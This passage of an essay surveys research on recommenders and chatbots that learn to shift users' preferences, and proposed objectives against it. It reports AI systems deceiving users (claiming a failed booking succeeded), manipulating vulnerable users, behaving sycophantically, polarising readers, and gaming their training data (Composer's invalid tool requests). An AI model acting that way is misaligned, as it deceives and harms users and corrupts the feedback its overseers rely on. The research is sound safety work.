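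Faster learning alone could cause faster change, so the researchers also compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Those trained with the outer loop changed users less than the others when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. The comparison is imperfect because the shift also affects accuracy. Users are easier to predict when only one type is left on the site, whatever the training method.

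Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift here. The copies of the site began with the same users but diverged, so a recommender that had adapted to one copy could be wrong for the next. Without population-based training, swapping mainly made learning harder.

### Polarise first, satisfy later

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies learners designed to plan ahead. A recommender can earn reward by showing people what they already like, or by changing their interests and then showing them what they have come to like. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the second route *user tampering*.

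They call tampering *learnable* if the system can affect a user's hidden interests and doing so would raise its expected reward. The system *exploits* tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Roughly, tampering is learnable when an incentive for it exists, and exploited when the learner pursues that incentive.

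Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation has a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source, and each user receives 30 recommendations. A "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% each of centrist and right-wing articles. When the system shows partisan users an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. This rule is based on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

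A Q-learning recommender learned a three-phase strategy. For a left-wing user, it mostly tested centrist and left-wing articles during the first quarter of the session. It then mainly showed right-wing articles, despite their low click rate, and switched to left-wing articles for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrist users did not polarise, and it showed them what they liked. The pattern also appeared with users the system had not been trained on.

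By a rough estimate, showing the strong left user eight right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones would lose about 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 clicks. If those eight articles raised the user's click rate on left-wing articles from 40% to 75%, the last 15 articles would bring 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 extra clicks, for a net gain of about 2.85.

A much simpler system received a similar total reward by picking sources at random for the first ten articles and then staying with whichever had the highest click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because Q-learning kept learning the polarising strategy when another strategy did about as well. But the simple system's random choices included articles from the other side, which polarised some users by accident, so part of its reward may have come from the same effect.

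### Language models trained on user feedback

Chatbot developers can collect reactions from users much as recommender companies do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded, which earned better ratings. In another, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, rated the model highly if it encouraged them.

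In the second setting, the researchers also ran a version in which only 2% of users responded well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement while giving the others appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by clues in their background descriptions, even when the descriptions did not say that a user was gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training, so a developer who relied on them could miss the harm.

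These results show that a learner can find the users whose feedback is easy to exploit, but most of the gain came immediately, from telling users what they wanted to hear, which doesn't require changing them. One setting came closer to user tampering. The model nudged undecided users towards a harmful action, such as trying smoking, because the simulated users who took it gave better ratings later in the conversation. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect that better methods would produce more effective manipulation.

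*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model to predict which chatbot replies users would give a heart, then used its predictions as part of the reward for a new chatbot. In a live test with real users, the version whose reward weighted these predictions most heavily received 28% more hearts. Users often give hearts at the end of a friendly conversation, and the chatbot learned to add phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. The team considered long-term outcomes, such as whether users return, harder to predict.

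Training on short-term approval can cause harm even when it doesn't reward long-term influence. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward. The model became *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people, affirmed their views, and sometimes encouraged anger or impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), users in a small live test had seemed to like the model, and the feedback data probably amplified the problem. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

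Sycophancy also has sources other than user feedback. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models at successive stages of training. Before preference training, in which models learn from preferences between answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies had conflicting results on whether models are sycophantic before they learn to follow instructions. These findings weaken the case for blaming preference training in general. They are less informative about systems like Meta's, because Yang and colleagues studied preference datasets, not repeated training on a live system's own users.

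The company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on live users. It uses their responses as rewards and can update the model as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training data. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written.

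The broken requests clearly show a deployed learner improving its score by changing its own data, although it changed what the log recorded rather than the users. The engineers also point out that real users can expose this behaviour because they notice when their work doesn't get done. Users are less likely to expose harmful behaviour when they like it, as many seem to have done with GPT-4o.

Training a chatbot to prolong conversations may also reward it for changing users' relationships with it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the person or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. A chatbot trained this way might learn to write such messages. The correlation does not show that these messages prolong conversations, because people who are already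 attached to a chatbot may both write more romantic messages and stay longer.

### How much the incentive matters

Both recommender simulations assume that articles change people in a particular way. Krueger and colleagues state that they built the shift into their simulated news site. Their experiment compares how different learners respond to such an effect, but it can't show how large the effect is in reality. The experiments on X and on a copy of YouTube suggest that effects on political opinions are modest or small over up to several weeks.

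Even a small effect on users can create an incentive, and a large platform may be able to detect the effect. By Hoeffding's bound, about 1.8 million independent responses are enough to measure a click rate to within a tenth of a percentage point. Kuaishou records far more than that every day. It is much harder to find which of thousands of past recommendations changed someone's behaviour.

Many current systems may also optimise over too short a period to respond to the incentive. OneRec's reward covers one video at a time, and YouTube's published method counted rewards over only a few hours. But engineers can act as an outer loop if they test several versions for a month and keep the one with the best retention. They then select partly for each version's later effects, even if every version is myopic. Each version also keeps the same users throughout the test, so its retention reflects the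 changes it caused in them. This selection pressure is probably much weaker than in the unit tests, where failures were most common with large populations and frequent selection. It may also be useful, since a long enough test would favour the substantive version of the two-item feed.

Users can come to harm even if no learner acts on an incentive to change them, and I find this objection the hardest to answer.

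Ordinary recommenders on the simulated news site also changed their users. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, a recommender that knew a user's interests exactly pushed those interests to extremes without planning to. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates perfectly rational users talking to a chatbot that is sycophantic at a fixed rate and has nothing to gain from their errors. Some users became convinced of false beliefs even when they knew the chatbot might be sycophantic, though less often than users who didn't suspect it.

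An incentive can still make the harm worse, because the learner then searches for changes that increase its reward and for the users on whom they work, as it did with the 2% of users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation suggests a way to separate the incentive's effect from drift that occurs without it in a simulation. Researchers could train one recommender on users whose tastes respond to recommendations and another on users whose tastes are fixed, then let both serve users whose tastes can change. The second recommender could not have learned that changing users increases its reward, so any change it causes is drift without an incentive. The difference between the changes the two recommenders cause would show how much the incentive adds.

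## Training objectives that do not reward changing users

Engineers who don't want to reward a recommender for changing its users first have to say which changes they object to. A feed that introduces someone to jazz changes that person, and so does a feed that makes them angrier. Some proposals accept any change that earned the system no reward. Others accept changes that would have happened without the system, or changes the person would approve of.

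### Reading an incentive off a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* can reveal an incentive before anyone trains a system. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw the learner's decision as a square, its reward as a diamond and everything else that matters as circles, with arrows from causes to effects. In a simple diagram of a recommender, two paths lead from the recommendation to the reward, which is a click:

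recommendation → click

recommendation → preference → click

Along the first path, people click because the item suits their preferences, while along the second, the recommendation changes those preferences. A learner has an *instrumental control incentive* on a preference if it gains clicks by influencing that preference. Everitt and colleagues prove that this incentive can exist only if a path runs from the decision to the reward through the preference. If there is such a path, at least one system that fits the diagram has the incentive, but the diagram can't show whether a particular system has it or how strong it is.

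For that, one needs numbers. Suppose an app recommends two articles in a row to the same person, and each can be balanced or outraged in tone. The chance of a click depends on whether the person has already seen an outraged article:

| | Balanced article | Outraged article |
|---|---|---|
| Before any outraged article | 50% | 30% |
| After an outraged article | 20% | 90% |

Two balanced articles get 1.0 clicks on average, and two outraged ones get 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2. A learner that maximises total clicks therefore starts with an outraged article, even though the person initially likes it less. To check for an incentive to change the person's taste, suppose the learner shows the outraged article first but the taste does not change. The best second article is then a balanced one, and the total is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The other 0.4 clicks come from the change in taste, so the learner has an incentive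 to cause it.

Engineers can choose what the reward depends on, even though they can't stop recommendations from affecting people. Everitt and colleagues suggest training a separate model of the user's original preferences and rewarding the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts. Changing the user then doesn't increase the recommender's reward. However, a model fitted to ordinary logs would include the effects of earlier recommendations. To avoid this, they suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the platform offered that post on its own.

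The incentive to change users can return if engineers keep the preference model up to date. Today's recommendation changes the person's taste, which changes their clicks, and those clicks change tomorrow's model and therefore tomorrow's reward. Someone who left the daily update out of the diagram would wrongly conclude that the system had no such incentive.

### Scoring items as if tastes had followed a baseline

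*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends this idea to longer sequences of decisions. The paper calls part of the world *delicate* if designers find it hard to say what state it should be in and a learner could easily do harm by influencing it deliberately. Political beliefs are a likely example, since designers don't want to specify which beliefs a recommender should encourage. They instead remove from the reward every effect that passes through the delicate part. To do this, they compute the reward as if the person's preferences had followed a baseline that doesn't depend on the learner's choice.

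With unchanged taste as the baseline in the earlier example of the two articles, starting with an outraged article now scores at most 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, while showing two balanced articles scores 1.0, so the learner shows balanced articles.

Now suppose the person clicks on 60% of outraged articles from the start, and the other numbers stay the same. Two outraged articles score 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 under the baseline, so the learner shows them. The person's click rate on outraged articles still rises to 90%, even though the learner gets no credit for the rise.

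In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a robot is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. It earns 1 point by the long path and 10 by the short one, but a person is blocking the short path. A robot trained in the ordinary way pushes the person into a river. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate, the robot takes the long path. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, even through a random error by the robot, the robot takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility useful in many cases, but a recommender built the same way would exploit a taste that it had created by accident.

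*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) says that an agent causes an outcome intentionally only if the outcome contributes to its utility. By this definition, the path-specific learner never intentionally changes anyone's taste. This protects the user only if unintended side effects are also unlikely to do harm, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. They acknowledge that stability is hard to prove.

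Their main test used the simulated news site of Krueger and colleagues, which is unstable because users become more interested in whatever they see. They tried three baselines: interests frozen at their starting values, interests as they would develop under random recommendations, and interests that follow a simple rule in which each user slowly becomes more interested in their favourite topic. Averaged over 100 runs, all three slowed the drift in interests with little loss of accuracy. None stopped it, and interests drifted even when the site recommended articles at random.

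Farquhar and colleagues did not treat loyalty as delicate, because they think a site may fairly earn more visits through good service. Loyalty therefore changed about as fast as before. But on this site, loyalty also determines which users the recommender serves, so the objective still rewards attracting people who are easy to predict. Farquhar and colleagues call choosing what to treat as delicate a complicated ethical decision.

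Estimating the reward is also difficult. An A/B test can measure how people behave after outraged articles and after balanced ones, but not how someone who has seen an outraged article would behave with the tastes of someone who hasn't. Farquhar and colleagues note that for effects that last more than one step, no experiment can determine this without further assumptions. Engineers would need a simulator of their users, and its errors would carry over into the reward.

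### Penalising the shift itself

A different approach is to predict how a recommender would change its users and penalise the change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe a user's preferences by a list of numbers u and an item by a list x. The item's value to the user is x·u, the sum of the products of matching entries. The chance of choosing an item from a varied list is proportional to

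exp(β x·u)

where β measures how consistently people pick what they value. If two items are worth 2 and 1, the user picks the better one 73% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 4.

Platforms record users' choices but not their preferences, so the researchers train a neural network to estimate a user's next preferences from what the user has seen and chosen. They adjust the network until the choice formula, applied to these estimates, predicts the user's next choice. Engineers can then feed the network its own simulated choices to forecast how preferences would develop under a recommender they have not deployed.

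They then compare the forecast with two baselines that they consider fairly safe: the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would develop under random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. The penalised learner maximises the equally weighted sum of the chosen items' value to the user under three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, their initial ones, and those they would have had under random recommendations.

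The experiment used simulated users who gradually adopt preferences that are easier to satisfy. The researchers also made users with certain preferences choose more consistently than other users, which gave a recommender that plans ahead an incentive to move users towards those preferences.

| Recommender | Value to current self | Value to initial self | Value to "random feed" self | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
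| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised planner satisfied its users best, but only after changing them to want things they had not initially valued. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced the value to current users by 30%, a bigger drop than the "slightly lower engagement" the paper describes. The penalised planner's sum is high partly because the planner was trained on that sum.

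In these runs the researchers used the simulation's true preferences, which no real platform has. When they trained the planners on the neural network's simulated users instead, the penalised planner still did far better, with a true sum of 15.52 compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised planner. But the network's estimate of the unpenalised planner's sum was 7.17, more than double its true value. A platform that relied on such estimates would have ranked the planners correctly but badly underestimated the harm done by the unpenalised one.

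In the two-item feed, the penalty also makes a planner that would have cared enough about future clicks to choose the substantive feed choose clickbait instead. Suppose the initial self is a reader who has just seen a substantive item, and the random feed is half clickbait. The initial self clicks on 70% of clickbait and 50% of substantive items, and the "random feed" self clicks on 50% and 35%. Adding these rates to the actual reader's click rate gives an all-clickbait feed a score of 0.3 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.5 and an all-substantive feed a score of 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.35 = 1.35. Readers' earlier selves would have clicked on the clickbait, but those clicks don't mean they would have wanted it.

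### Which self should judge

Choosing a baseline gives one version of a person priority over the others. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine this choice in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They extend a Markov decision process so that the reward function changes with the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. The reward function for each cognitive state can then give the same recommendation a different score.

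In the paper's main example, an app can show Bob conspiracy videos or leave him alone. At first Bob rates a conspiracy video at −100 and being left alone at 10. After one video he becomes a believer and rates the videos at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the app stops showing him the videos, he returns to his original views.

Over ten recommendations, leaving Bob alone earns 100 points. Showing him a video every time earns −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 if each Bob rates his own moment. The researchers argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks use roughly this rule. They compare eight rules in all:

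| Who judges each recommendation | Does Bob get the videos? | Where the rule goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at that moment | Yes | It rewards making him a believer |
| Bob at the end | Yes | It does so even for a single recommendation |
| Bob at the start | No | It can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Bob as he would have become without the app | No | It gives no credit for doing better than that |
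| Bob at each moment, with influence forbidden | No | It often permits only inaction |
| Bob at that moment, looking one step ahead | No | It favours clickbait |
| One self that the designers pick | Depends on the pick | The designers may pick wrongly |
| Every self Bob could become, compared with inaction | No | It blocks any change that one self opposes |

Optimizing for a user's initial preferences can even create an incentive to change the user. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though poetry would make him miserable. A system that serves his original ambition encourages him to write, and keeps doing so after he has come to hate it.

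The last rule in the table, the most cautious, allows a policy only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among those policies, it selects one that no other policy improves on for all selves. But original Bob already gets his best outcome when the app does nothing, so the rule allows only inaction.

That seems right for Bob. The researchers then give the same numbers to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the sofa. She rates a nudge to exercise at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is energised, she rates the nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. A rule that uses only the numbers must treat both cases alike, so if it stops the system from showing Bob the videos, it also stops the system from nudging Diana to exercise.

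The researchers accept that inaction is hard to define in practice, and a feed always has to show something. They doubt that any single objective is right in every setting, but point out that people often help their friends acceptably without a rule that works in every setting.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that any system people use will influence them, and propose to limit how much. Let Δ(t) be the distance between a user's expected preferences at time t under the new policy and under a baseline policy. Their *bounded influence* constraint sets two limits:

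Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t

B is a budget for the whole period, and δ caps the distance at any one time. The baseline may vary with the setting. For an educational system, it could be the influence of a human tutor.

A lasting change uses up some of the budget at every step, even if the user is delighted with it. If a feed introduces someone to jazz and their preferences stay 0.1 away from the baseline, a budget of 10 runs out after 100 steps. The second limit, which Kanwal and Tran present as a limit on speed, caps the size of the gap between preferences and the baseline, so a policy could create the largest allowed gap in one step.

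Comparing expected preferences can also hide large changes. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, someone indifferent to politics may drift to either extreme. If the extremes are +1 and −1 and equally likely, the expected preference is still 0 and Δ is 0, even though the person is certain to end up at an extreme. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes would reveal the change.

Even a cap on a person's reliance on an adviser that holds at all times may not prevent large losses. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models this reliance with the person's preferences held fixed. A cap limits how much control the person can lose from now on, but it does not undo past steering. Suppose a person has a 5% chance of following each suggestion, and following any one of them leads to a bad situation with no way out. After 100 suggestions, the chance that they have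 avoided it is 0.6%. A limit that engineers check only at launch is weaker still, because reliance can grow afterwards.

Kanwal and Tran add other constraints, including *reflective endorsement*, which limits how much the person may regret what happened once it is over. On its own, this constraint has the same weakness as letting Bob's final self judge, because Bob has no regrets once he has become a believer. The influence budget helps by limiting how much he can change. But Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when someone's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination.

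### Desires that people endorse

Philosophers offer another way to tell welcome influence from unwelcome influence. Harry Frankfurt separated first-order desires, such as wanting to keep scrolling, from second-order desires, such as wanting not to want to scroll. Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves* that people are more authentic when they act on desires they endorse on reflection. By this standard, a recommender may change what someone wants as long as the change brings their desires closer to the ones they want to have.

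Clicks reveal little about such desires, and Brown argues that recommenders frustrate them by relying on behavioural signals. But recommendations can also help people understand themselves. Brown imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She doesn't begin to see that she would rather paint until a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself as a lawyer. A feed might prompt the same question, but a reward based on her old tastes would give it no credit for doing so.

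Brown wants recommenders that users can control and that explain their suggestions. Users' settings would be better evidence of what they endorse than their clicks are. User control doesn't fully solve the problem, because second-order desires (desires about what to desire) also change. Brown accepts that people partly construct these desires, often with advice from others, so a recommender could influence the desires that people use to judge it.

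### The case for looking only one step ahead

Myopic training is simpler than these methods. Engineers reward each recommendation only for its immediate result, so they don't need a baseline, a model of preferences or a theory of whether a user's earlier or later preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues add that a short horizon rules out strategies that take many steps. But as in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues, a myopic learner can still change users by accident, and selecting among versions of the learner can restore the incentive to change them.

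An objective may be safe even if it looks more than one step ahead. In Oberman's model, an adviser can send a message that builds dependence. The message lowers approval by 0.1 points now and, with a user who starts with no reliance, raises it by 0.01 points in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.95, the later gains total 0.097 in a session of 15 rounds and 0.102 in one of 16. The best strategy therefore never builds dependence in 15-round sessions, but does in 16-round ones. This assumes that the user's reliance returns to its starting level between sessions, which wiping the system's memory does not ensure.

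A myopic learner also fails to account for the later harm a recommendation can do. In the two-item feed, it shows only clickbait, and the platform loses about 200 clicks per 1,000 items. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

A path-specific objective does no better here if the designers treat the reader's disappointment as delicate, because it then removes the penalty for disappointing readers along with the reward for changing them. Clickbait gets more clicks than a substantive item whether the baseline reader is contented or disappointed.

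The designers could instead treat political views as delicate and disappointment as an ordinary part of the state. The learner would then take readers' disappointment into account when planning, without being rewarded for changing their politics. This is an advantage over myopia, but it works only if the platform can distinguish the two in its data. Penalising clickbait directly would also work, but only if the engineers already know that it does harm and can recognise it.
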